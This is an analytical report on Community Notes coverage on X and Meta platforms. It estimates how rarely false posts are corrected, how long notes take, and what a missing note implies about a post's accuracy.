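Purnell estimates that if people fully rated the 7,040 notes that were short of ratings, X would display 6,193 of them. That is probably too high, because the estimate uses each program's success rate among notes that ended up as Helpful or Not Helpful, which leaves out the notes that X flagged for one-sided support. The flagged notes outnumbered the 7,040 by more than two to one, so many of the 7,040 would probably have divided raters too.

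### Notes that call a post accurate

Wack and Warren read X's scoring code as it stood in August 2026 and traced to it X's refusal to display notes that defend a post as "not misleading". Two rules in the code can give a note Helpful status, and both skip these notes. The rules that reject notes do apply to them, and one of those rules exists only to reject low-scoring notes of this type.

Birdwatch once gave "not misleading" notes the same statuses as any other note. X stopped in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the tweet didn't need a note. Later that year it began assigning them some statuses again, but not Helpful. Two from the 2021 pilot still have Helpful status, and X says it plans to make that status available to "not misleading" notes in future.

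Contributors still write "not misleading" notes, which make up 19.6% of all the notes in X's public data, and raters don't especially dislike them. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, 60.6% of the ratings on "not misleading" notes were Helpful, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. Across all of X's data since 2023, the Helpful share was a few points lower for "not misleading" notes than for "misleading" ones.

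None of the AI programs had written a note classifying a post as "not misleading." Purnell attributes this to a technical restriction, but X allows that classification in its instructions for AI note writers, so the people who run the programs may not have used it.

Because of the display rule, a missing note never means the crowd checked a post and found it accurate. The hidden notes that call a post "not misleading" are a poor guide to accuracy anyway. Wack and Warren found that contributors had written one on 5.0% of the posts Grok classified as true and 6.6% of those it classified as false, and raters slightly preferred the notes on false posts. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that a post with a note saying no note is needed is more likely than other posts to end up with a displayed correction. People seem to write these notes when a post is already in dispute. X would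 have to apply a bridging test to them before showing them, and it is unknown how well the notes that passed would identify accurate posts.

### What silence says about the crowd's view

Nobody has proposed a note on most posts, so the crowd hasn't expressed a view on them. When somebody does propose a note, raters seldom reject it outright. Purnell's figures, which combine AI and human notes, include 383,124 notes that X had not displayed. Only 16,848 of these, or 4.4%, had the status Not Helpful. About 87% still needed more ratings, and the rest had no status yet.

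Raters are judging the note, so even an outright rejection isn't an endorsement of the post. They may think that the note is badly sourced, misses the point or corrects an obvious joke, and a bad note can be attached to a false post.

The ratings carry some information about accuracy. Wack and Warren studied posts that someone had called misleading in a proposed note. X displayed such a note on 27.5% of the posts that Grok judged false and on 15.5% of those it judged true. Grok makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that a challenged post is more likely to appear without such a note if it is accurate. Still, X displayed no such note on nearly three-quarters of the challenged posts that Grok judged false, so objections often stay hidden even when they appear to be right.

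The absence of a note on X therefore doesn't show that most people who considered a post believed it. A majority of the raters may have agreed that the post was misleading, but there were too few raters on one side or too few overall. The same is true on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta adds no note if people disagree about it or agree that it is unhelpful, so the post looks the same in both cases.

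## How many false posts are corrected

The strength of silence as evidence depends mainly on coverage (s), the share of false posts that get corrected, since silence can't multiply the odds that a post is accurate by more than 1 / (1 − s). To measure coverage directly, someone would have to draw posts at random, establish which ones were false, and count how many of those had notes. Nobody seems to have done this for a whole platform, and the best-known statistics about Community Notes don't measure coverage. Several groups have checked smaller sets of false posts and found notes on between 3% and a little over 20% of them.

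### Why publication rates don't measure coverage

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed every Community Note in X's public data from January 2021 to March 2025, more than 1.76 million notes in 55 languages. Over 90% of them never reached the public (Chopra, 2025, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*). This figure is a share of notes, so it does not show what share of false posts X leaves uncorrected.

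Suppose there are 100 false posts. If contributors write ten notes about one post and none about the other 99, and X displays one of the ten, the publication rate is 10% and coverage is 1%. If they write ten notes about every post and X displays one on each, the publication rate is still 10%, but coverage is 100%.

Contributors often write several notes about the same post. Wack and Warren counted 10,925 notes on 4,565 posts, or 2.4 per post, and more than a quarter of the notes were "not misleading" notes, which X never displays. A single prolific account can also shift the publication rate. The institute found a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and X displayed 3.1% of them. Without that account, the publication rate would have been slightly higher, but about 1,300 fewer notes would have appeared.

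Counting posts is more useful than counting notes only if the count includes posts that nobody wrote a note about. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) examined 283 misleading election posts on X. Fortune (2024) reported its finding that accurate notes "were not displayed" on 209 of them, or 74%. This wording implies that contributors had written an accurate note for every post in the sample. If so, X displayed accurate notes on 26% of the posts that had one. The share for all false posts must be lower, because many never have an accurate note written for them.

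The figures for Meta are mostly counts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November 2026, and a Meta spokesperson told him that the average was 240 a day. At that pace, Meta would display 50,000 notes in seven months, so the total it announced in September probably counts published notes, as Mündges assumed. But the number of false posts on Meta's platforms in that month is unknown, so 240 notes a day could mean high coverage or almost none. Mantzarlis also found that many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of correcting anything.

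### Samples of false posts

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026. Only 13 of the posts it found had a displayed note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard said X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims. The newspaper mentions only "dozens" of posts, but these two figures imply a total of 188 or 189.

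NewsGuard's 93.1% figure must be a share of posts, although its summary refers to claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that there were 27 claims, and no whole number out of 27 comes to 93.1%. It also reports that posts spreading 23 of the claims went unflagged, so X had apparently put a note on at least one post for each of the other four, or 15% of the claims. For a model that has retrieved a particular post, the relevant figure is the 6.9% of posts that had notes, because a note on someone else's post doesn't appear on this one unless X matches the two.

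Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It reported in September 2026 that 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts had a corrective note. The Instagram posts without a note included some that alleged fraud in New York's mayoral election, spread falsehoods about vaccines for children or presented nicotine pouches as good for health.

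A Meta spokesperson replied that its programme was newer than X's and would need time. This is reasonable, since Meta launched the programme in April 2025 and had published only about 900 notes by that September. The 3.0% therefore includes months in which a correction was very unlikely, and coverage of recent Instagram posts may be higher.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) took two samples of 50 false posts with high engagement on X. The posts in one sample were about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024 and had more than 111 million views in total. X displayed a note on 10% of them, and half of the rest had a proposed note that X had not displayed. The posts in the other sample were about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and X displayed a note on just over 20% of them.

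| Source | Posts | Who judged them false | Displayed note | Most that silence can do to a claim at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, in The Straits Times | About 188 on X, 2026 midterms | NewsGuard | 6.9% | 51.8% |
| Indicator | Instagram posts since April 2025 | AFP | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Indicator | X posts since April 2025 | AFP | 20.5% | 55.7% |
| ISD | 50 on X, 2024 hurricanes | ISD | 10% | 52.6% |
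| ISD | 50 on X, Trump's attacker, 2024 | ISD | Just over 20% | About 56% |

The last column assumes that contributors never flag an accurate post. If they sometimes do, silence is weaker evidence than the table shows.

Some of these percentages are imprecise. The hurricane figure of 10%, for example, is five posts out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. But even if 22% of false posts were corrected, the absence of a correction would raise the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 56%.

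### Posts that users asked Grok to check

Those samples contained only false posts, so they can't show how often accurate posts get notes. Wack and Warren's main sample includes both false and accurate posts, 29,294 in all, which people on X had asked Grok to check.

Wack and Warren used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people also coded 100 of the answers. When a person and the model both chose true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time. Wack and Warren labeled each post with Grok's first true or false verdict on it. The results below cover only the 19,042 posts that had such a verdict.

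Because Wack and Warren took the notes from X's October release, contributors had had at least seven months to respond to each query.

| | Grok judged false | Grok judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,257 | 9,785 |
| Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| X displayed such a note, as a share of posts that had one | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| X displayed such a note, as a share of all posts | 7.0% | 1.6% |

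The last row is the product of the two rows above it. For false posts, 0.254 × 0.275 is 0.070, and for true posts, 0.100 × 0.155 is 0.016.

Both writers and raters helped separate false posts from true ones. Contributors were 2.5 times as likely to write a critical note on a post that Grok judged false as on one it judged true, and X was then 1.8 times as likely to display the note. Critical notes on true posts got more ratings (a median of 79, against 45 for those on false posts), but a smaller share of those ratings were Helpful.

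Coverage is low mostly because nobody wrote a critical note on three-quarters of the false posts. If X had displayed every critical note that contributors wrote, s would have been 25.4%, but f would have risen to 10.0%. The absence of a note would still have been weak evidence, raising the probability that a claim was accurate only from 50% to 54.7%.

### The likelihood ratio in real data

If Grok's verdicts are correct, s is 0.070 and f is 0.016, and the likelihood ratio of silence is:

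(1 − 0.016) / (1 − 0.070) = 0.984 / 0.930 = 1.058

X displays notes on 16 of every 1,000 accurate posts and 70 of every 1,000 false ones. In a set with 1,000 of each, 984 accurate posts and 930 false ones would have no note. A post without a note would then have a 51.4% chance of being accurate (984 / 1,914), compared with 50% for any post in the set.

A displayed note is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Of the 86 posts with a note, 16 are accurate, so a note lowers the probability that a post is accurate from 50% to about 19%. The absence of a note raises that probability only slightly because just 4.3% of the posts have one.

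By the same figures, X is withholding a critical note on 268 of the 1,914 posts without a displayed note. Of these, 84 are accurate and 184 are false, so a post with a withheld critical note has a 31% chance of being accurate. The chance is 54.7% for a post on which nobody has written a critical note. Someone who looked for withheld notes in X's public data would therefore learn more than someone who only saw that no note was displayed.

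Wack and Warren also weighted each post by its likes, because people see popular posts more often. Coverage rose to 11.1% and the false-flag rate to 2.1%. At those rates, the absence of a note raises the probability that a claim is accurate from 50% to 52.4%. They say the weighted figure may understate the coverage of popular posts, because they counted likes after notes had appeared, and notes tend to reduce engagement.

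The estimated false-flag rate may be too high, because a displayed note doesn't always dispute a post's main claim. Wack and Warren had Claude Sonnet 5, another language model, classify the 171 notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true. By its classification, 57.3% of these notes called the central claim false, so either the note or Grok was wrong. Another 37.4% didn't dispute the central claim but criticized the framing, added context, corrected a detail or reported that the situation had since changed. But the false-flag rate has little effect on the result. If it were zero, the absence of a displayed note would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 51.8%, instead of 51.4%.

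### Errors in Grok's verdicts

Grok's ratings of posts are imperfect. Wack and Warren cite earlier work by Renault and colleagues, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

Wack and Warren checked Grok's verdicts with a model from Perplexity, which searched the web and judged 600 cases without access to Grok's answers. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. Agreement between two models may exaggerate their accuracy, because both can make the same mistake.

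Wrong verdicts would usually make notes look less discriminating than they are. If some of the posts in the "true" column are really false, for example, some notes counted as false flags are really corrections. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half the posts are false, that Grok mislabels true and false posts equally often, with probability e, and that its mistakes are unrelated to whether a post has a note. The posts that Grok calls false are then a mixture, with a share of 1 − e really false and a share of e accurate. The posts it calls true are the reverse. The display rates in the two columns are therefore:

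0.070 = (1 − e)s + ef

0.016 = es + (1 − e)f

Adding the two equations removes e and gives s + f = 0.086. Coverage, s, is highest if f is zero, which makes it 8.6%. In that case, the absence of a correction multiplies the odds that a claim is accurate by 1.094, which raises a probability of 50% to 52.2%.

f would be zero if e were 0.016 / 0.086, or 18.6%. That is close to the rate at which Perplexity's model disagreed with Grok, so the true figures could lie near this limit. A higher error rate would make f negative, which is impossible, so the 42% disagreement between Grok-3 and the fact-checkers can't all come from random errors of the kind assumed here. Some of it presumably comes from the "uncertain" category and from difficult posts on which the fact-checkers also disagreed.

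The limit of 8.6% holds even if Grok's mistakes aren't random. If half the posts are false and X displays notes on 4.3% of all posts, the notes cover at most 8.6% of the false posts, even if every note is on a false post. Coverage could be higher only if fewer posts were false. If a quarter were false, it could reach about 17%, and the absence of a note could raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 54.7%. However, when Wack and Warren used Perplexity's judgements to correct Grok's, they estimated that 50.2% of the verdicts should be "true", with an interval from 46.3% to 54.3%.

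Grok might also have read the notes and copied their conclusions, which would make the notes look more accurate than they are. This can't have happened often with displayed notes, because very few of the posts had one before the first query.

### How the choice of posts affects coverage

People can only question posts they have seen, and they tend to question posts that look doubtful. Contributors choose posts in much the same way, so coverage is probably higher among posts that users asked about than among all false posts.

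Popular posts are much more likely to get notes. Wack and Warren divided their posts into five equal groups by number of likes. X displayed notes on 0.1% of posts in the least popular group, where the median post had 161 likes, and on 6.2% in the most popular, where the median was about 36,000. About half the posts in each group were true by Grok's verdict, so X can't have displayed notes on much more than 0.2% of the false posts in the bottom group or 12% in the top one. The absence of a note is therefore practically no evidence that an obscure post is accurate, though for a very popular post it could raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 53%.

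Fact-checkers' choice of what to check also affects coverage. When AFP publishes an article about a false post, contributors can link to it in a note. ISD cites a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that fact-checking organisations were the third most cited source in notes. Contributors have no such article to link to when no professional has examined a false post, so the 20.5% that Indicator found on X is probably too high for false posts in general. Even among posts that professionals have checked, most go uncorrected. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* reports the same pattern around the 2024 European elections.

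Other biases lower the estimate. Fact-checkers and NewsGuard concentrate on contested political claims, on which raters often fail to agree. Contributors also write many notes about scams and advertisements, which people may seldom ask Grok about. Wack and Warren cite a study by Bobek and colleagues that found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive notes. Coverage of some kinds of false post could therefore be well above 7%.

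The sample also omits deleted posts, and people delete posts more often after a note appears. Suppose that 1,000 false posts had been deleted before Wack and Warren collected their data, and that half of them had carried a note. Notes would then have covered about 11% of all false posts, including the deleted ones, instead of 7%. This adjustment matters for judging how well contributors do their work, but it matters less for a model that fetches live posts, because it can't fetch deleted ones.

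How much these biases matter for a model depends on how it found the post. If a user on X asks Grok about a post, Wack and Warren's sample is close to the right comparison. A model that finds a little-read post while researching something else should assume that false posts like it are corrected less often than those in the sample.

### Whether coverage is falling

Community Notes depends on volunteers, and X seems to have trouble keeping them. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month had fallen. Of those who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of a later group. Indicator's reporters suspected that people lose interest when X doesn't publish their notes. ISD found that the numbers of ratings and active raters had been roughly flat for two years, although X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November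 2025.

The number of notes has nevertheless recovered. Contributors wrote 796,001 notes calling a post misleading in 2024, 658,489 in 2025 and 756,993 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Wack and Warren. AI programs account for part of the increase. They may also make up for some of the lost volunteers, since Purnell found that X needs only about a third as many ratings for each AI note it displays.

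Publication rates have also moved in both directions. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the rate for English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. Across all languages, X displayed 10.7% of the notes in Laprevotte's replay, which ran from November 2025 to August 2026. Roughly a third of all the notes X has displayed since 2021 come from those ten months, so the system's output is not shrinking.

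Coverage could still be falling if the number of false posts is growing faster than the number of notes. None of these studies checks comparable samples of false posts from different dates, so they can't show whether it is. X corrected 10% of the hurricane posts in 2024 and 6.9% of the midterm posts in 2026, but the subjects were different and the hurricane sample was too small for the gap to mean much.

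Even a large change in coverage would have little effect on what a model can infer from the absence of a correction. With a false-flag rate of 1.6%, that absence raises the probability that a claim is accurate from 50% to 50.5% if coverage is half of what Wack and Warren found, and to 53.4% if it is double.

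## How long corrections take and whether the retrieved copy shows them

The posts in Wack and Warren's sample had at least seven months to get a note. A model that someone asks about an hour-old post is in a very different position. Let F(t) be the share of eventual notes that X already displays when a post is t hours old. A false post then has a note by that time with probability s·F(t), and an accurate post has one with probability f·F(t), provided that notes arrive equally fast on both. The ratio becomes:

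likelihood ratio of silence at age t = (1 − f·F(t)) / (1 − s·F(t))

When a post first goes up, F(t) is zero and the ratio is 1. A missing note is then no evidence of accuracy, because no post that new could have one, whether it is true or false. As notes arrive, the ratio climbs towards (1 − f) / (1 − s), its value once every eventual note is up. A missing note therefore becomes stronger evidence over time, but coverage limits how strong it can get.

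### What the published delays measure

Published delays for Community Notes range from about six hours to nearly three days, mainly because some researchers measure from when the post goes up and others from when someone writes the note. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, measured from both points for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, divided the wait into two stages for 30,791 notes on health. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) has figures from an earlier period.

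| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median (hours) | Average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | Post | X displays a note | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| ISD, one year of notes | Post | Helpful note | Over 15 | – |
| ISD, 2024 hurricanes | Post | Visible note | – | 46 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post | First Helpful note | 15.3 | 65.7 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Note written | Helpful status | 6.2 | 21.7 |
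| Wu and colleagues, health | Post | First note written | 10.4 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, health | First note written | First verdict | 7.2 | – |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Probably note written | Helpful status | – | 26 |

The median times from post to displayed note are similar, at around 15 hours. The averages differ more because a few very late notes can raise an average a lot. ISD's 46-hour figure also covers only the 10% of sampled hurricane posts that received a note.

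Wu and colleagues add their two medians to get a total of 17.6 hours, although the sum of two medians may not equal the median of the whole wait. Their second median also covers the time to any verdict, including Not Helpful, so it doesn't always show when a correction appeared. Still, the two medians suggest that it takes at least as long for somebody to write a note as for raters to reach a verdict on it. One health post in ten waited more than 49 hours for its first note, and one verdict in ten took more than 76 hours after that.

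The 26-hour average was still being cited in late 2026, but its starting point had changed. Laprevotte writes that notes appear on average 26 hours after a post is published. He cites *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which gives no starting point and cites Mohammadi and colleagues. Mohammadi and colleagues calculated the figure from notes written up to January 2025, and their next sentence is about the delay between writing a note and reaching Helpful status. If they measured from when the note was written, 26 hours is close to the 21.7 hours that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found for the same stage, and it leaves out the time between the post and the note.

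Most of these figures describe notes from before late 2025, when X began testing a new scoring method after complaints that notes were slow. But *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly grew. AI-written notes don't seem to reach a verdict much faster than human ones, since Purnell found a median time of 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human ones.

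### Silence when someone asks

Posts spread much faster than contributors can correct them. For tweets without a displayed note, *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* found that half of all retweets came within five hours and 80% within 16.

People also ask Grok their questions early. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, the median first note was written half an hour after the first question, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after it. Only 5.7% of the displayed notes appeared before the first question. The table combines this timing with the study's coverage of 7.0% and false-flag rate of 1.6%. Its times are measured from the first question, when the post may already have been up for some time.

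| Time since first question | Share of eventual notes displayed | Likelihood ratio of silence | A claim at 50% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 1.003 | 50.1% |
| 1 hour | 11.4% | 1.006 | 50.2% |
| 7.3 hours | 50% | 1.028 | 50.7% |
| 1 day | 82.7% | 1.047 | 51.2% |
| 1 week | 96.8% | 1.056 | 51.4% |

At the time of the first question, about four in every 1,000 false posts have a note, as does about one in every 1,000 accurate posts. The other 996 false posts and 999 accurate posts have none, so a model answering at that point can ignore a missing note and lose almost no information about whether the post is accurate.

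The calculation assumes that notes appear equally fast on true and false posts. That may be wrong, but it makes little difference here because only 55 posts had a displayed note before the first question. Even if Grok had judged all 55 false, the ratio would be 1.006.

Other evidence is also scarce in those first hours. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a post with 2.9 million views about a batch of results in which the candidate Spencer Pratt seemed to gain no votes. Screenshots of the results matched what news sites had briefly shown while the Associated Press's figures lagged. X's Collaborative Notes feature produced a note repeating the error, citing NBC News and Wikipedia, and other contributors wrote notes that only cited Grok. DiResta points out that Grok was only retrieving what was in circulation, often the rumour itself.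 None of the erroneous notes reached consensus, so in this case the slow procedure kept bad corrections off the post.

Replies arrive sooner than notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours, whereas notes took 24.3 hours on average. A search tool that returns replies could therefore give a model an objection long before it could return a note. The absence of debunking replies would also be far better evidence of accuracy than the absence of a note, if accurate posts seldom attract them. But if nearly every post draws hostile replies, finding some is only weak evidence that a post is wrong.

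### Notes that disappear

F(t) can only rise, but X sometimes takes a note down after displaying it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status. Some posts that lost a note had another that stayed up, but 9,828 of the 35,265 posts (28%) kept none, so a later copy of them would show no note.

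Displaying a note brings a surge of new ratings. Contributors whose views resemble the writer's tend to support the note, while those with opposing views tend to rate it negatively. Chuai and colleagues modelled what would have happened without this polarisation and concluded that it contributed substantially to the disappearances, especially through the opposing raters. Losing Helpful status is therefore poor evidence that a note was wrong. If an older copy of a post has a note and the live page doesn't, a model should still read the note and check its source.

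Wack and Warren counted the notes on display in October 2026, so their early figures leave out any that X showed at the time of the question and later withdrew. If X had withdrawn 30% of all the notes it ever displayed by then, and those notes had the same timing and the same mix of true and false posts as the rest, including them would raise the ratio at the first question from 1.003 to 1.004.

A note's status locks two weeks after someone writes it, and after that the post can gain a correction only if a contributor writes another note. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the longer contributors waited after a post to write a note, the less likely the note was to become Helpful and the longer it took to do so. So once a post is several weeks old, "too early" is no longer a good explanation for why it has no correction, and low coverage is the main one left.

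### Old copies and lost notes

For a stored copy, t is the age of the post when the software copied it. If a crawler saved a post one hour after publication, the copy reflects one hour of crowd correction, even if a model retrieves it a year later and the date on the post makes it seem that contributors had a year to correct it.

The copy may also have lost a note that was there. Let c be the probability that a copy preserves a displayed note, which is the same quantity as r in the earlier formula for imperfect retrieval. The coverage that the model experiences is then c·s·F(t), and the ratio is:

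likelihood ratio of silence in a copy = (1 − c·f·F(t)) / (1 − c·s·F(t))

Suppose a crawler copies posts when they are 15 hours old, by which time X displays about half of the eventual notes, and the crawler's software keeps half of the notes displayed. Then c·F(t) is 0.25. With Wack and Warren's rates, 1.75% of the copies of false posts and 0.4% of the copies of accurate ones include a note. The absence of a note therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is accurate by 1.014, which raises the probability from 50% to 50.3%.

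Because the terms multiply, a good value for one can't make up for a bad value for another. If a model fetches a three-year-old post through X's standard API, contributors have had plenty of time to correct the post, but c is zero for ordinary notes, so the ratio is exactly 1. The absence of a note on a perfect copy of a minute-old post is just as uninformative, because contributors have had too little time to add one.

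A correction on one platform may also be missing from copies of the claim on another. For *Community Notes Across Platforms*, annotators matched claims from corrected X posts to posts on Bluesky over two weeks in May and June. Some of the Bluesky posts appeared before the X note became Helpful. When the others appeared, a correction was already public on X, but Bluesky doesn't display X's notes. A model might find the correction if it searches for the claim instead of relying on the one post it has retrieved.

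### Deleted posts

Some people delete a post once it has a note, so the posts that remain online are not a representative sample. The best evidence that notes cause deletions comes from comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40, the score a note needed for display. These posts should be much alike, apart from whether readers saw the note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) made this comparison and estimated that displaying a note raised the odds of deletion by 103%.

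This could bias any study of live posts, though perhaps not by much. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's original sample had been deleted, made private or removed. If that is the rate for posts without a note, doubling the odds gives about 21% for posts with one. For 7.0% of the surviving false posts to have notes, X would have had to display notes on about 7.8% of all the false posts, including those no longer visible.

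*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) recovered records of deleted posts from a site called the Community Notes Leaderboard. It compared authors whose corrected posts were later deleted with those whose posts stayed up, and found no significant difference in how their posting activity changed after the correction.

Deletion has two opposite effects for a model that reads live posts. It removes more false posts than accurate ones, so a live post is slightly more likely to be accurate than a post chosen from everything ever published. But it also removes posts with notes, so a larger share of the remaining false posts have no note, which makes the absence of a note weaker evidence of accuracy.

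An invented example shows how deletion and the absence of a note together affect the share of accurate posts. Of 1,000 accurate posts and 1,000 false ones, 20 of the accurate posts and 100 of the false ones receive notes. Half the posts with notes are then deleted, and none of the others. This leaves 990 accurate posts and 950 false ones, so deletion raises the accurate share from 50% to 51.0%. Counting only the posts without a note leaves 980 accurate and 900 false, which raises the share further, to 52.1%.

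A model that mixes the two populations can count the deletions twice. If it starts from the 51.0% that holds for live posts and applies the original coverage of 10%, it gets 53.2%. A starting estimate based on live posts needs coverage measured on live posts, which in this example is 50 out of 950, or 5.3%.

Stored copies have the reverse problem, because they can outlast both the note and the post. A model that reads one could check whether the original is still online, but the result would be weak evidence of whether the claim is true. If false posts disappear more often only because of notes, the rates above imply that 12.2% of false posts and 11.7% of accurate ones are gone. A post's disappearance would then lower the probability that its claim is true from 50% to 48.8%.

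## Partisan, topical and national differences in correction

The 7.0% coverage that Wack and Warren found is an average, and how often X corrects false posts may vary widely with their author, subject and country. The best-known difference is that X displays more than twice as many notes on posts by American Republicans as on posts by Democrats.

### Where the ratio of 2.3 comes from

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied English notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called an English post misleading. X's notes data doesn't identify a post's author, so they looked up each author and inferred their party, mainly with two existing methods based on the accounts a person follows. When the methods disagreed, or one gave no result, a language model, GPT-4o mini, classified the author from their 500 most recent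 posts. Authors stayed in the sample only if at least two of the three classifications agreed, which left 218,382 notes on 162,228 posts.

Of these notes, 60.05% were on posts by Republicans, or 1.50 for every note on a post by a Democrat. X displayed 10.41% of the notes on Republican posts and 6.78% of those on Democratic posts, a ratio of 1.54. Together, these differences meant that X displayed 2.3 notes on Republican posts for every one on a Democratic post.

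The paper reports that 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic posts were flagged, 13,658 against 5,911. Those figures add up to its total number of displayed notes, so a post with two displayed notes probably counts twice. The ratio also depends on how party is assigned, falling to 1.7 with one of the two methods alone and 2.1 with the other. It ranges from about 1.8 for posts on the economy to 4.5 for posts on health.

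### A difference in sharing or a difference in correction

Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans on X share more misleading content. They considered whether Republicans might post more overall, but Democrats posted more in a random sample of 474,394 English posts. They also considered whether Democrats might be overrepresented among contributors, which could explain why contributors wrote more notes on Republican posts. In that case, the bridging algorithm should have reduced the imbalance because it requires support from both sides, but the imbalance grew from 1.50 among proposed notes to 2.3 among displayed ones.

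Some evidence for a real difference is independent of notes. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examined the links that politicians posted. By one of its two databases of website quality, the share of US Republicans' links to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. Politicians aren't typical users, and an untrustworthy site can carry a true story, but the choices of note contributors and raters can't have affected these figures.

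The rival explanation is that a false post is more likely to get a note if a Republican wrote it. Contributors might notice these posts more often, users might request more notes on them, or raters might agree about them more easily.

Contributors check the other side's posts more often than their own side's. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarises Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand's study of the Birdwatch pilot. Democrats were three times as likely to check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, while Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. Suppose each party's contributors wrote 100 notes in those proportions. Republican posts would receive 75 notes from Democrats and 40 from Republicans, and Democratic posts would receive the other 85. The ratio of notes on Republican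 posts to notes on Democratic posts would be 1.35, most of the way from parity to 1.50. However, Democrats may have concentrated on Republican tweets because they found more errors there. A later analysis, *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024), found that Republican contributors directed a slightly larger share of their flags at the other side than Democratic contributors did.

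More partisan contributors flag tweets about as accurately as less partisan ones. Martel and colleagues assessed 461 tweets that contributors had flagged. About 79% of the flags from both the more and the less politically extreme halves of contributors were on false tweets, and the more extreme half produced twice as many flags. This is reassuring about existing notes, but it doesn't show that they cover both parties equally. A contributor who checks only the other party's posts can flag them accurately and still miss all the falsehoods from their own party.

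The most direct evidence for unequal attention comes from posts on which users had asked for a note. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 98,685 English posts with at least five requests each, using GPT-4.1 to rate how misleading each post was. After adjusting for that rating and other characteristics, it found that posts from the most Republican-leaning accounts had about 11% higher odds of getting a note than posts from the most Democratic-leaning ones. Just over half of the posts got a note, so this is a difference of roughly 55% against 52%, much too small to account for the ratio of 1.50 among proposed notes. Some of it may also reflect real differences in accuracy, because GPT-4.1 and a panel of student annotators agreed on whether a post was misleading for only 80% of posts.

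The pilot gives no sign that raters agree more easily about notes on Republican posts. Democrats usually write these notes, which need some Republican support to be displayed. Republicans rated 25.9% of Democrats' notes helpful, whereas Democrats rated 43.3% of Republicans' notes helpful. By those figures, X should have displayed a larger share of the notes on Democratic posts, but in 2023 and 2024 it displayed a smaller share.

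A more plausible explanation is that contributors write notes on different kinds of account on each side. Joe Biden's account attracted 1,011 proposed notes in the sample, and X displayed 13. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that X displayed notes on fewer than 0.1% of the Harris campaign's posts that had a proposed note, while conspiracy and parody accounts had high rates. If a larger share of the notes on Democratic posts concern party leaders, about whom raters disagree, X will display fewer of those notes even when they are correct. Renault and colleagues adjusted for topic, follower count, verification and number of posts, and still found about 63% higher odds of display for notes on Republican posts. The mix of accounts therefore probably explains only part of the gap, unless those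 adjustments miss what makes a party leader's posts divisive.

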